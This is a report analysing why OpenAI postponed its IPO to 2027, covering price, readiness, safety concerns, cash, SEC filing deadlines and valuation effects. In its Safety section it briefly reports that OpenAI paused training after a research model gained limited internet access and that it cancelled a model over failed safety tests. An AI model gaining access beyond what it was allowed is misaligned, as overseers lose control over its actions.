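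Anthropic's experience was mostly encouraging for OpenAI's IPO. Investors bought $93.5 billion of Anthropic's shares while technology stocks were falling. They accepted founder control, enormous computing commitments and an operating loss in the latest quarter, and those who held their shares until 4 December had made money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) calls the listing a benchmark for a possible OpenAI IPO. Forlini saw the rise in Anthropic's shares as a hopeful sign for OpenAI, if it fixes its own problems and times its listing well. Anthropic's success is weaker evidence that investors would accept a quarterly loss of $13.5 billion, because Anthropic's loss was less than a twentieth of that.

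The more lasting harm to OpenAI may come from how Anthropic uses the money. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The listing added $117.6 billion before fees, bringing the total to about $264 billion, minus whatever Anthropic has spent since September. OpenAI has somewhere between $100 billion and $130 billion and is burning it much faster. Both companies need chips and data centers, which are in short supply, and Anthropic can now pay for far more of them in advance.

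## The explanations for the delay, tested against the record

By waiting, OpenAI let its main rival sell shares first. Lise Buyer, who advises companies on IPOs, explains in Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* that the first company to list helps decide which firms investors compare it with and which measures of success they use. OpenAI gave up that advantage after it had already hired banks and filed a draft S-1.

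People close to the company, analysts and its own executives have offered four explanations for the delay: OpenAI couldn't get the price it wanted, its finances and organisation weren't ready, public alarm about AI safety made it a bad time to list, or it had so much money that it didn't need to hurry. OpenAI began to lean towards 2027 in June, and the evidence about that shift points mainly to price, which depended partly on the company's losses. The safety alarm came too late to explain the shift, but it may have helped rule out a 2026 listing in September. OpenAI's cash made it possible to wait but doesn't explain why the company wanted to.

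### Price

The New York Times reported on 25 June that OpenAI's advisers had given Altman a choice between listing in 2027 at a $1 trillion valuation and listing sooner at a lower one. The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* says he called anything below $1 trillion a "nonstarter", and that the newspaper's sources were three people involved in the discussions. A $1 trillion valuation would be 17% higher than OpenAI's valuation in March.

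SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had given the advisers a reason for caution. It had raised more than $85 billion that month in what was then the largest IPO in history, but by 25 June its shares had dropped to $153 from a high of $202. Investors who bought at the offer price, which PitchBook gives as $135, were still 13% ahead, while those who bought at the higher prices of the following days had lost money. The advisers also warned that individual investors would probably show little enthusiasm while technology stocks were so volatile.

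PitchBook's July note argues that OpenAI's management must not have expected investors to value the company at $1 trillion, because otherwise it would have listed and taken the money. The note adds that nothing else stood in the way, since OpenAI had filed its draft, hired its banks and, in May, defeated a lawsuit by Musk that had threatened its restructuring. But those steps don't show that OpenAI was ready to list. A company can file a draft before it is ready to report to public shareholders every quarter, and OpenAI's finance chief reportedly thought it wasn't ready.

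Price alone doesn't seem to explain the delay. By mid-September, private investors were discussing a valuation of $1.2 trillion, and technology stocks had not yet begun their autumn fall. Altman had ruled out a 2026 listing four days before those talks became public, and he didn't reconsider, although a valuation above $1 trillion should have revived the plan if price were the only obstacle.

But private investors set their price for a much smaller sale than the IPO. In October 2025 Reuters reported that OpenAI had discussed raising at least $60 billion in its IPO, according to PYMNTS. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI found only about $11 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. To sell five times as many shares, it would probably have had to accept a lower price. Anthropic's IPO supports this. At the multiple its buyers paid, OpenAI would have been worth about $880 billion,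 which is below Altman's minimum.

These results make the advisers' caution look sensible, but Altman didn't have them on 11 September. That month OpenAI reportedly thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion. His minimum may have risen with the offers, so that $1.2 trillion was no longer enough. But no one has reported this, and if his minimum can rise after every offer, no offer could be evidence against the price explanation.

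### Finances and readiness

Friar had been telling associates since October 2025 to expect a 2027 listing. In early April 2026 The Information reported that she thought OpenAI was not organisationally ready to list that year, while Altman wanted to list as early as the fourth quarter. She also doubted that slowing revenue growth could support about $600 billion of spending on servers, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI IPO Tensions*. The Decoder describes her objection to 2026 more specifically as a concern about meeting a public company's reporting requirements.

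The Information titled its programme about the story *OpenAI’s Internal IPO Rift, SpaceX’s Uphill Starlink Mobile Battle, Tech’s Storytelling Boom* (2026), and said that Altman had left Friar out of key financial meetings. Fortune (2026) adds that since August 2025 she had reported to Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, rather than to Altman. That is an odd arrangement for a company preparing an IPO, because the finance chief normally has to defend the accounts to investors.

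When the Wall Street Journal reported the same worry about computing costs on 27 April, Friar and Altman replied jointly that this was "ridiculous" and that they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can", according to The Standard's *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets*. Their reply didn't address the date of the IPO, or whether OpenAI could meet the disclosure standards of public markets, a doubt that the Journal report attributed to Friar, according to another Fortune article (2026).

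In an April note, PitchBook took the denial as a sign that the report was close to accurate. That inference is weak because executives deny false reports too. Stronger evidence is that several newsrooms described Friar's view in much the same way over ten months, and that OpenAI ended up with the year she had preferred.

In the April note, PitchBook's analyst also called mid-to-late 2027 a realistic time for the IPO, because investors would need several more quarters of results to judge whether OpenAI could turn its huge computing commitments into cash. PitchBook published this six weeks before SpaceX listed, so an analyst could foresee a delay from OpenAI's finances without looking at the stock market. In July, however, the same analyst wrote that readiness had never been the constraint. His April forecast deserves more weight because he made it in advance, although the first half of 2027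 is a little earlier than he predicted.

Gene Munster, a technology analyst and investor, told Fortune in April that the report of missed targets was true but that people were reading too much into it, since OpenAI was still growing.

Losing executives didn't help. Simo was on medical leave by late April and stepped down in July to recover from a long-term illness. In August Brad Lightcap, a senior executive, announced that he was leaving after eight years. Two days later the revenue chief, Denise Dresser, left after eight months. CNBC reported that some investors worried about disorder at the top, according to 中新经纬's *OpenAI计划2027年或更早上市* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Brockman answered that the turnover wasn't especially unusual and that OpenAI's departures attracted more attention. The August departures can't explain a preference that OpenAI already had in June, though they would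 have made an autumn listing harder to organise.

Sales growth alone didn't set the IPO date. If finances were holding the listing back, good results should have brought it forward, and in August Friar told staff that the company might list before 2027 if it kept growing. On 8 September she told a Goldman Sachs conference that enterprise revenue had risen 32% between June and July, as Estrada reported. Three days later, in the middle of OpenAI's fastest-growing quarter of the year, Altman ruled out 2026. But losses were also rising, and higher sales don't necessarily make a company better at preparing its accounts.

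Waiting also changes which financial results investors will see. PitchBook pointed out in July that an autumn listing would have invited comparison between OpenAI's 2025 results and Anthropic's first operating profit, while a 2027 prospectus would show results for 2026. The later results have helped OpenAI little so far, because its losses have grown in dollars, though they have shrunk relative to sales.

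Management was still trying to improve the figures in December. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Brockman's memo made revenue the company's "north star" ahead of the listing. OpenAI would have had less reason to change its priorities if it had thought its results were already good enough for public investors.

### Safety

Altman gave this explanation himself in his Fortune interview on 11 September, saying that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Earlier that week Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, had resigned from Anthropic and announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

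His post set off calls to slow AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slowdown, and Altman and Musk later backed him, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Altman told Fortune that OpenAI had to work out what safety would require and how companies and governments could cooperate. Altman also tied the listing to "what the moment is like in society with this technology", Garfinkle reports.

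He explained the link more clearly on Bloomberg TV on 29 September. Dina reported him as saying that OpenAI was adjusting to a new level of AI capability and wanted to make some decisions "without the pressure of being a newly public company". If a listed company stops training a model, unhappy investors can sell quickly, which most investors in a private company can't do. The falling price also makes employees' shares worth less, so managers may hesitate to stop training.

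OpenAI was making decisions of this kind. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026) reports that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over failed safety tests. If the company had listed in September as planned, the second pause would have fallen around the time it was selling shares or in its first weeks as a public company.

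These decisions make it easier to believe that Altman meant what he said, since OpenAI accepted commercial costs for safety. But they don't show that safety caused the delay. A company can pause training because a model is dangerous and still postpone its IPO for a different reason, such as too low a price.

The dates are the main problem with the safety explanation. OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027 in late June, nearly eight weeks before it announced the first pause and about eleven weeks before Coxon resigned. The day after OpenAI announced that pause, Friar discussed the timing of the IPO with staff. In the remarks CNBC reported, she talked about growth, the money raised in March and Anthropic's plans, but not safety. Her full remarks aren't public, so she may have mentioned safety in the rest.

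A related idea does go back to early June, when Altman sent staff a message telling them to expect an IPO within a year. In it he also discussed recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that can create better AI without much human help. The faster that seemed to be approaching, he wrote, the more advantageous a delay could be, as Babu reported for Reuters in *OpenAI expects to go public 'within the next year,' the Information reports* (2026). He reasoned that the world might change in surprising ways and that a company might have good reasons to be private while it did, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’*.

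That message predates the report about price by more than two weeks, so Altman didn't invent the whole argument in September to cover for a disappointing valuation. But he was describing a possibility, and his reason was broader than safety. In the same message he said OpenAI's need for money to build data centers could bring the IPO forward.

Anthropic's listing also weakens the safety explanation. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and its chief executive was calling for a slowdown, yet the company published its S-1 about six weeks later and listed in November. Investors bought the shares, so the public mood didn't make a listing impossible for a leading AI company.

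Altman could reply that Anthropic took a risk he preferred to avoid. The two companies could also differ in how much safety work they had left to do. The worry that shareholders would control OpenAI is less convincing, because a foundation controls it, much as the co-founders hold most of the votes at Anthropic. Unless OpenAI changes its structure, public shareholders couldn't vote to end a pause. But they could sell their shares, and OpenAI would need them or other investors whenever it wanted to raise more money.

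Garfinkle took the safety concerns seriously but wondered whether it was easier to talk about apocalyptic fears than about present problems. OpenAI had a reason to prefer the safety explanation, which sounds better than a low price or a large loss. US securities law also limits how a company may promote an offering before its S-1 is public, so Altman could hardly have told a magazine that he was holding out for a higher valuation. His silence about price is therefore poor evidence that price didn't matter.

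### Enough money to wait

Friar has made this argument most consistently. On the All-In podcast in early June, she called an IPO "just another way to fundraise" and said the $122 billion round was meant to give OpenAI "maximum flexibility", according to Podcast Digest's episode summary, *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*. She repeated the point to staff in August, saying it was fine if Anthropic listed first because "we are running our own race", Dina reported.

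PitchBook backed her up in a July note, finding no agreement that obliged OpenAI to list by a certain date. Employees who want to sell shares often push a company towards an IPO, but OpenAI was preparing a tender offer, which lets staff sell some of their shares while the company stays private. In a June message, Altman gave the price as $687.69 a share, the same as in the March round.

SoftBank also has one less reason to want a listing by spring, now that its $40 billion loan has been repaid. Quartz noted in June that the loan was due in March 2027, and a listing before then would have made SoftBank's OpenAI shares easier to sell or borrow against.

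In December 2025, Altman said he was "0%" excited to run a public company, though he was in some ways excited for OpenAI to be one, according to Fortune (2025). A month later, Fortune relayed a report that OpenAI was racing to list in the fourth quarter of 2026, ahead of Anthropic. Leaks through the spring described Altman as the one pushing for an early date. OpenAI was probably in a hurry to list at that point, so something must have changed between January and late June. The March funding could be part of the change, but banks and lawyers kept preparing for an autumn listing for months after it was in place.

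Altman told Fortune that OpenAI didn't "feel pressure", and within three weeks the company was seeking a bridge round of at least $30 billion. The two are more compatible than they first appear, because he was talking about pressure to go public, and private money lets a company avoid that. OpenAI also may not have urgently needed the money, since investors had made the first approach.

Friar's claim about flexibility was stronger in the summer than it is now. PitchBook compared the $122 billion March round with an expected cash burn of about $27 billion for 2026, a rate at which the money would last four and a half years. At the $45 billion OpenAI now expects to burn, it would last two years and eight months. That may be partly why OpenAI kept looking for investors after it cut the price and size of the autumn round.

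However, having enough money isn't a reason to wait. OpenAI could have used its March cash to wait for a better price, improve its accounts or deal with safety problems. If it had seen no benefit in waiting, it could have listed in the autumn of 2026 and added to its reserves.

### Which reasons mattered when

Price is the explanation with the most direct evidence for June. The New York Times had sources in the discussions, who described a specific choice and Altman's answer. Finances are hard to separate from price because investors pay less for a company that loses more, so the two explanations may describe the same problem. Readiness is a separate explanation, since a company that can't yet meet reporting requirements should wait even if investors offer $1 trillion. Nobody has reported whether OpenAI would have accepted such an offer in June.

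The executives may also have had different reasons for accepting 2027. By most accounts, Friar wanted that date because of OpenAI's spending and lack of preparation, while Altman wanted 2026 until his advisers told him it would mean accepting a valuation of less than $1 trillion. PitchBook's July note gives a similar account, in which the fall in SpaceX's shares settled an eight-month argument.

Altman's decision in September to rule out a 2026 listing, which OpenAI had until then left possible, is harder to explain. Private investors were offering to value the company at more than $1 trillion, sales were growing quickly and the stock market was still strong. The case that safety concerns contributed to the delay is strongest here, because the alarm was new. But OpenAI had also just lost two more senior executives, and it may already have fallen behind on preparation. CNBC reported in June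 that OpenAI had held no investor meetings for an IPO. Anthropic was holding them by August. Altman may have been sincere about safety even though the decision was already mostly made.

Named executives gave the safety and flexibility explanations, but they had an interest in making the delay look responsible and voluntary. The accounts of price and readiness come from unnamed people, who may have had their own motives for talking. Those accounts are more specific, though, and Friar's preference for 2027 was reported long before there was a delay to explain.

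A listing in the first half of 2027 would leave time for a better price, another set of annual accounts and more safety work, so the new date doesn't help to distinguish between these explanations.

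## What a listing in the first half of 2027 requires

To list by the end of June 2027 at the pace Anthropic set, OpenAI has to publish its S-1 by 4 June. It will also need audited accounts for the whole of 2026, unless it lists by mid-February. Neither requirement rules out a June listing, but two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI may have to list at a valuation below the $1.25 trillion it is seeking from private investors.

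### From the draft to the first day of trading

SEC staff read a company's draft S-1 and send back written comments, usually asking for clearer explanations or more detail. The staff don't judge whether the shares are a good investment. The first comments typically take about a month. The company replies with a revised draft, and the process repeats until the staff have no more questions. OpenAI had submitted its draft by 8 June 2026, so it has had time for several rounds.

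The company must then publish the S-1 at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings where executives and bankers present the company to large investors. The SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* sets this condition, and the SEC kept it when it loosened other rules on confidential drafts in March 2025, according to the accounting firm BDO's *New Accommodations for Nonpublic Review of Draft Registration Statements* (2025). The company must also publish its confidential drafts, so readers will be able to see what OpenAI changed after June.

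During the road show, the banks collect orders. When it ends, the SEC declares the S-1 effective, which allows the company to complete the sale. The company and its banks usually set the price that evening, and trading starts the next day.

### When accounts become too old

Under the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), a first-time filer's latest balance sheet can be at most 134 days old when the S-1 takes effect. Third-quarter figures are an exception and remain usable until the 45th day of the new year. After that, the company must include audited accounts for the year just ended.

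OpenAI's leaked accounts follow the calendar year, so the 45th day after its year-end is Sunday 14 February 2027. Monday is a federal holiday, which moves the deadline for using older accounts to Tuesday 16 February. *2026 SEC Filing Deadlines and Staleness Dates for Public Companies* (2026), by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, gives the same date. From 17 February, OpenAI needs audited figures for the whole of 2026. If its auditors finish sooner, it has to use the new accounts sooner, according to the rule's text on FindLaw.

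The practical limit is a few days earlier, because banks normally want a comfort letter, in which the auditors give them some assurance about the figures in the S-1. Kirkland & Ellis put the last day for a comfort letter on September figures at 11 February.

A listing by then could use accounts that end in September, just before OpenAI's run rate stopped growing. The company would still have to disclose the slowdown if it was important to investors, because omitting it would expose the company to lawsuits. To list by then at Anthropic's pace, OpenAI would also have to publish its S-1 by 19 January. No report suggests that it plans to move that fast.

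OpenAI can use its audited 2026 accounts for a listing until 14 May. To list after that date, it must add first-quarter 2027 figures, which can be unaudited and will remain usable until 12 August.

The SEC may change some of these limits before OpenAI lists. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) proposes letting listed companies report every six months instead of every quarter. It would also tie the age limit for interim figures to the due date of a company's next regular report, according to the accounting firm BPM's *SEC Proposes to Give Public Companies the Option of Semiannual Reporting*. That could ease a June listing but not one in March, because the proposal doesn't change the age limits for annual accounts, according to Grant Thornton's *SEC proposes optional semiannual reporting*. The law firm Davis Polk describes a separate proposal that would let companies use some audited accounts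 for longer. Both proposals were still pending at the end of October, so OpenAI has to prepare under the current rules.

### Sample calendars for March and June

OpenAI has not published a timetable. The dates below are illustrative and assume 24 days between the public S-1 and the first trade, as in Anthropic's listing.

| Step | March listing | June listing |
|---|---|---|
| Audited 2026 accounts ready | By 1 March | By 24 May |
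| First-quarter 2027 figures ready | Not needed | By 24 May |
| S-1 becomes public | 1 March | 24 May |
| Road show can start | 16 March | 8 June |
| S-1 takes effect, price set | 24 March | 16 June |
| First day of trading | 25 March | 17 June |
| First quarterly report due | 17 May | 16 August |

The March schedule is tight. OpenAI's auditors would have to finish within 60 days of the end of the year, which is the annual report deadline for large companies that have been listed for at least a year. OpenAI has never had to meet that deadline, and Friar reportedly doubted in the spring of 2026 that the company was ready for public reporting. Trading would start on the last market day before the Easter weekend, so a one-week delay would push the listing into April.

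OpenAI could give itself more time by publishing the S-1 by 16 February with figures through September, then adding the audited accounts before the road show. Anthropic similarly added its third-quarter results a week after publishing its S-1. If OpenAI misses the 16 February date, it can't even submit another confidential draft without the audited accounts, according to the accounting firm Deloitte's *2.4 Financial Statement Periods Presented*.

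A June listing would be easier for OpenAI's accountants, who would have 54 days to prepare the first-quarter figures. Anthropic needed only about 33 days for its third quarter. But investors would also see two full quarters of results from after the run rate stopped growing. If sales are still flat in the spring, waiting until June will have made the shares harder to sell.

### What the S-1 would reveal

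A company of OpenAI's size has to provide balance sheets for two year-ends, and income and cash flow statements for three years. For a listing in March or June, those three years are 2024, 2025 and 2026. Readers could check the leaked quarterly losses against an audited total for 2026, and see how much of the $130 billion on the balance sheet is cash. The cash flow statement would show how much of the expected $45 billion burn went on servers and other equipment.

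In the notes to its accounts, OpenAI would explain how it counts sales through cloud partners. That could show whether those sales are large enough to explain the gap between the $50 billion and $70 billion run rates. OpenAI would also have to describe its main computing contracts in the S-1. In its own S-1, Anthropic gave the minimum it owed each of its three large cloud suppliers, and similar figures would show how much of OpenAI's spending is fixed. Investors would also learn how much of OpenAI its largest shareholders own and exactly what powers the foundation has.

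Investors would not see everything before the IPO. Companies can leave out commercially sensitive contract terms, as Amazon did with the milestone in its OpenAI deal. S-1s rarely contain sales forecasts, so OpenAI's forecast of $105 billion for 2027 might never appear in one. BDO notes that the SEC releases its comments and the company's replies no earlier than 20 business days after an S-1 takes effect. That would be too late for anyone deciding whether to buy in the IPO.

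OpenAI might also be able to disclose less. Another SEC proposal from May would let large IPO candidates provide fewer years of accounts and less detail in the S-1, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Discusses SEC’s Proposed Filer Status Framework and Expanded Disclosure Relief*.

### What OpenAI would have to do afterwards

Once listed, OpenAI would have to publish results within 45 days of the end of each of the first three quarters of its fiscal year. After a March listing, the first of these reports would be due less than eight weeks after trading began. The first annual report would be due within 90 days of the end of the year, and later ones within 60. OpenAI would also generally have four business days to report major events, such as signing or ending an important contract.

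Auditors would also have to test OpenAI's internal controls, the checks that keep its accounts accurate. Ro Sokhi, a partner at the accounting firm UHY, said in Thomson Reuters' *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions* that companies such as OpenAI need this test by their second annual report, but could wait 60 months after the IPO under the SEC's proposal. If OpenAI lists in 2027, the test would come with its annual report for 2028 under the current rules, and not before 2032 under the proposal. The longer wait would save OpenAI some money but give investors less assurance about its accounts.

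### How the price would be set

Before the road show, OpenAI and its banks will choose a price range. Investors will then tell the banks how many shares they want and how much they would pay. Companies and their banks usually set the final price below the highest one that would sell every share, so that orders comfortably exceed the shares on offer. They do this because buyers expect some reward for taking part, and because a fall in the share price on the first day would make later share sales harder.

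Anthropic will be the main comparison. Buyers in its IPO paid about 22 times annualized revenue (four times the latest quarter). At that multiple, OpenAI needs quarterly revenue of $14.2 billion to be worth $1.25 trillion. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion. A steady run rate of $50 billion a year, or $12.5 billion a quarter, would make the company worth about $1.1 trillion at 22 times revenue. At 32 times, the multiple implied by Anthropic's share price on 4 December, the same revenue would make it worth $1.6 trillion. Investor sentiment in the spring could therefore affect the price more than an extra quarter of growth.

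That is close to what the two investors told the Financial Times. According to Faisal, they thought OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment towards AI improved. The newspaper also pointed to Anthropic's disappointing IPO price and OpenAI's much larger losses. Anthropic's shares have since recovered, but OpenAI's losses remain. The two investors are unnamed, and they had a reason to talk the price down if they were still deciding whether to join the bridge round.

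### What a lower price would cost bridge investors

According to *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026), Friar confirmed in a television interview that the $1.25 trillion valuation is pre-money. If OpenAI fills the $20 billion round, its shares will be worth $1.27 trillion at the bridge price. The table shows what would then happen to $100 million invested in that round, and to the same sum invested in March, at different IPO prices. It ignores any shares given to staff in the meantime.

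| Value of all existing shares at the IPO price | Bought in the bridge round | Bought in March |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion | $118 million | $173 million |
| $1.27 trillion | $100 million | $147 million |
| $1.1 trillion | $87 million | $127 million |
| $880 billion | $69 million | $102 million |

The valuation in the headlines could hide a loss for the bridge investors. If OpenAI raised $60 billion in the IPO and newspapers reported a valuation of $1.25 trillion including that money, the existing shares would be worth $1.19 trillion. The bridge investors would then be down 6%.

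Bridge investors might not be able to sell straight away, either. Existing shareholders usually agree not to sell their shares for about six months after an IPO, a period called a lock-up. Bridge investors' returns would therefore depend on the share price months after the listing.

Preferred stock gives bridge investors little protection against a low IPO price, because it normally turns into ordinary shares at the IPO. For protection, they would have needed to negotiate a ratchet, a clause that grants them extra shares if the IPO price is low. No ratchet has been publicly reported for OpenAI's bridge round, and the company hasn't disclosed the terms.

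A ratchet would cost OpenAI's other shareholders little because the round is small relative to the company. If the existing shares were worth $1 trillion at the IPO price, the bridge investors' $20 billion stake would be worth about $15.7 billion. Making up the $4.3 billion difference would cost the other shareholders about 0.4% of what they own. The S-1 should show whether OpenAI agreed to a ratchet.

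### Who bears the delay

#### SoftBank and Microsoft

SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% after the June report that OpenAI might wait until 2027 to list. It was their sharpest one-day drop in months, and SoftBank's investors had been betting on an early listing, Dina reported. Shares in Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs also slipped, since a delayed IPO delays the banks' fees. OpenAI may not account for all of SoftBank's drop, because SpaceX's shares had also fallen far below their peak and technology stocks in general were volatile that week.

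At the bridge price, SoftBank's stake of about 13% is worth roughly $165 billion, compared with the $64.6 billion it had paid by October. At an IPO valuation of $880 billion, the stake would be worth about $114 billion, still a large profit. But that profit is hard to turn into cash, and SoftBank has to pay interest on the bonds it sold in September whether or not OpenAI lists. It still bought more in the first part of the bridge round, according to Ehsan.

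Microsoft needs a listing much less. Its stake is worth at most about $300 billion at the bridge price, less than 8% of Microsoft's market value of $3.94 trillion in early November. Changes in the value of the stake affect Microsoft's reported profit. Ehsan found that OpenAI added $207 million to Microsoft's net income in the September quarter, after reducing it by $3.1 billion a year earlier. A lower valuation would reduce future gains, but Microsoft's cloud business matters far more to its shareholders.

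#### Employees

If OpenAI had listed in September 2026 with a six-month lock-up, its staff could have started selling their shares on the stock market in March 2027. With the same lock-up, a June 2027 listing would delay that to December.

A tender offer lets those who can take part sell shares before the IPO. OpenAI was preparing one in June at $687.69 a share. The bridge round implies a price of about $1,010, so an employee who sold 1,000 shares in the tender would have given up about $320,000 on paper. But if the IPO valued the existing shares at $880 billion, each would be worth only about $700, and employees who kept their shares would have waited a year or more for a gain of about 2%.

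#### Oracle, Nvidia and CoreWeave

OpenAI's suppliers need it to pay its bills, whether or not it is listed, and its cash should last well beyond June 2027. The delay would hurt them if it left OpenAI with less money for computing in later years. Oracle probably has the most to lose, since it is borrowing heavily to build data centers for OpenAI. CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI are worth much less than Oracle's. A cash shortage at OpenAI could reduce Nvidia's chip sales, lower the value of its OpenAI shares and leave it paying the OpenAI obligations it has guaranteed.

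On 4 December, the day of the report that OpenAI's run rate had stalled, Nvidia's shares fell 8% and CoreWeave's fell 12%. Investors had known about the new IPO window for three days, so the delay itself is unlikely to have caused the falls. Forlini also attributed them to the turmoil around Nvidia after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. CoreWeave depends on the supply of AI chips, so the hearing may have hurt its shares too. Anthropic's shares were roughly flat, which suggests that investors were more worried about OpenAI and Nvidia than about demand for AI models in general.
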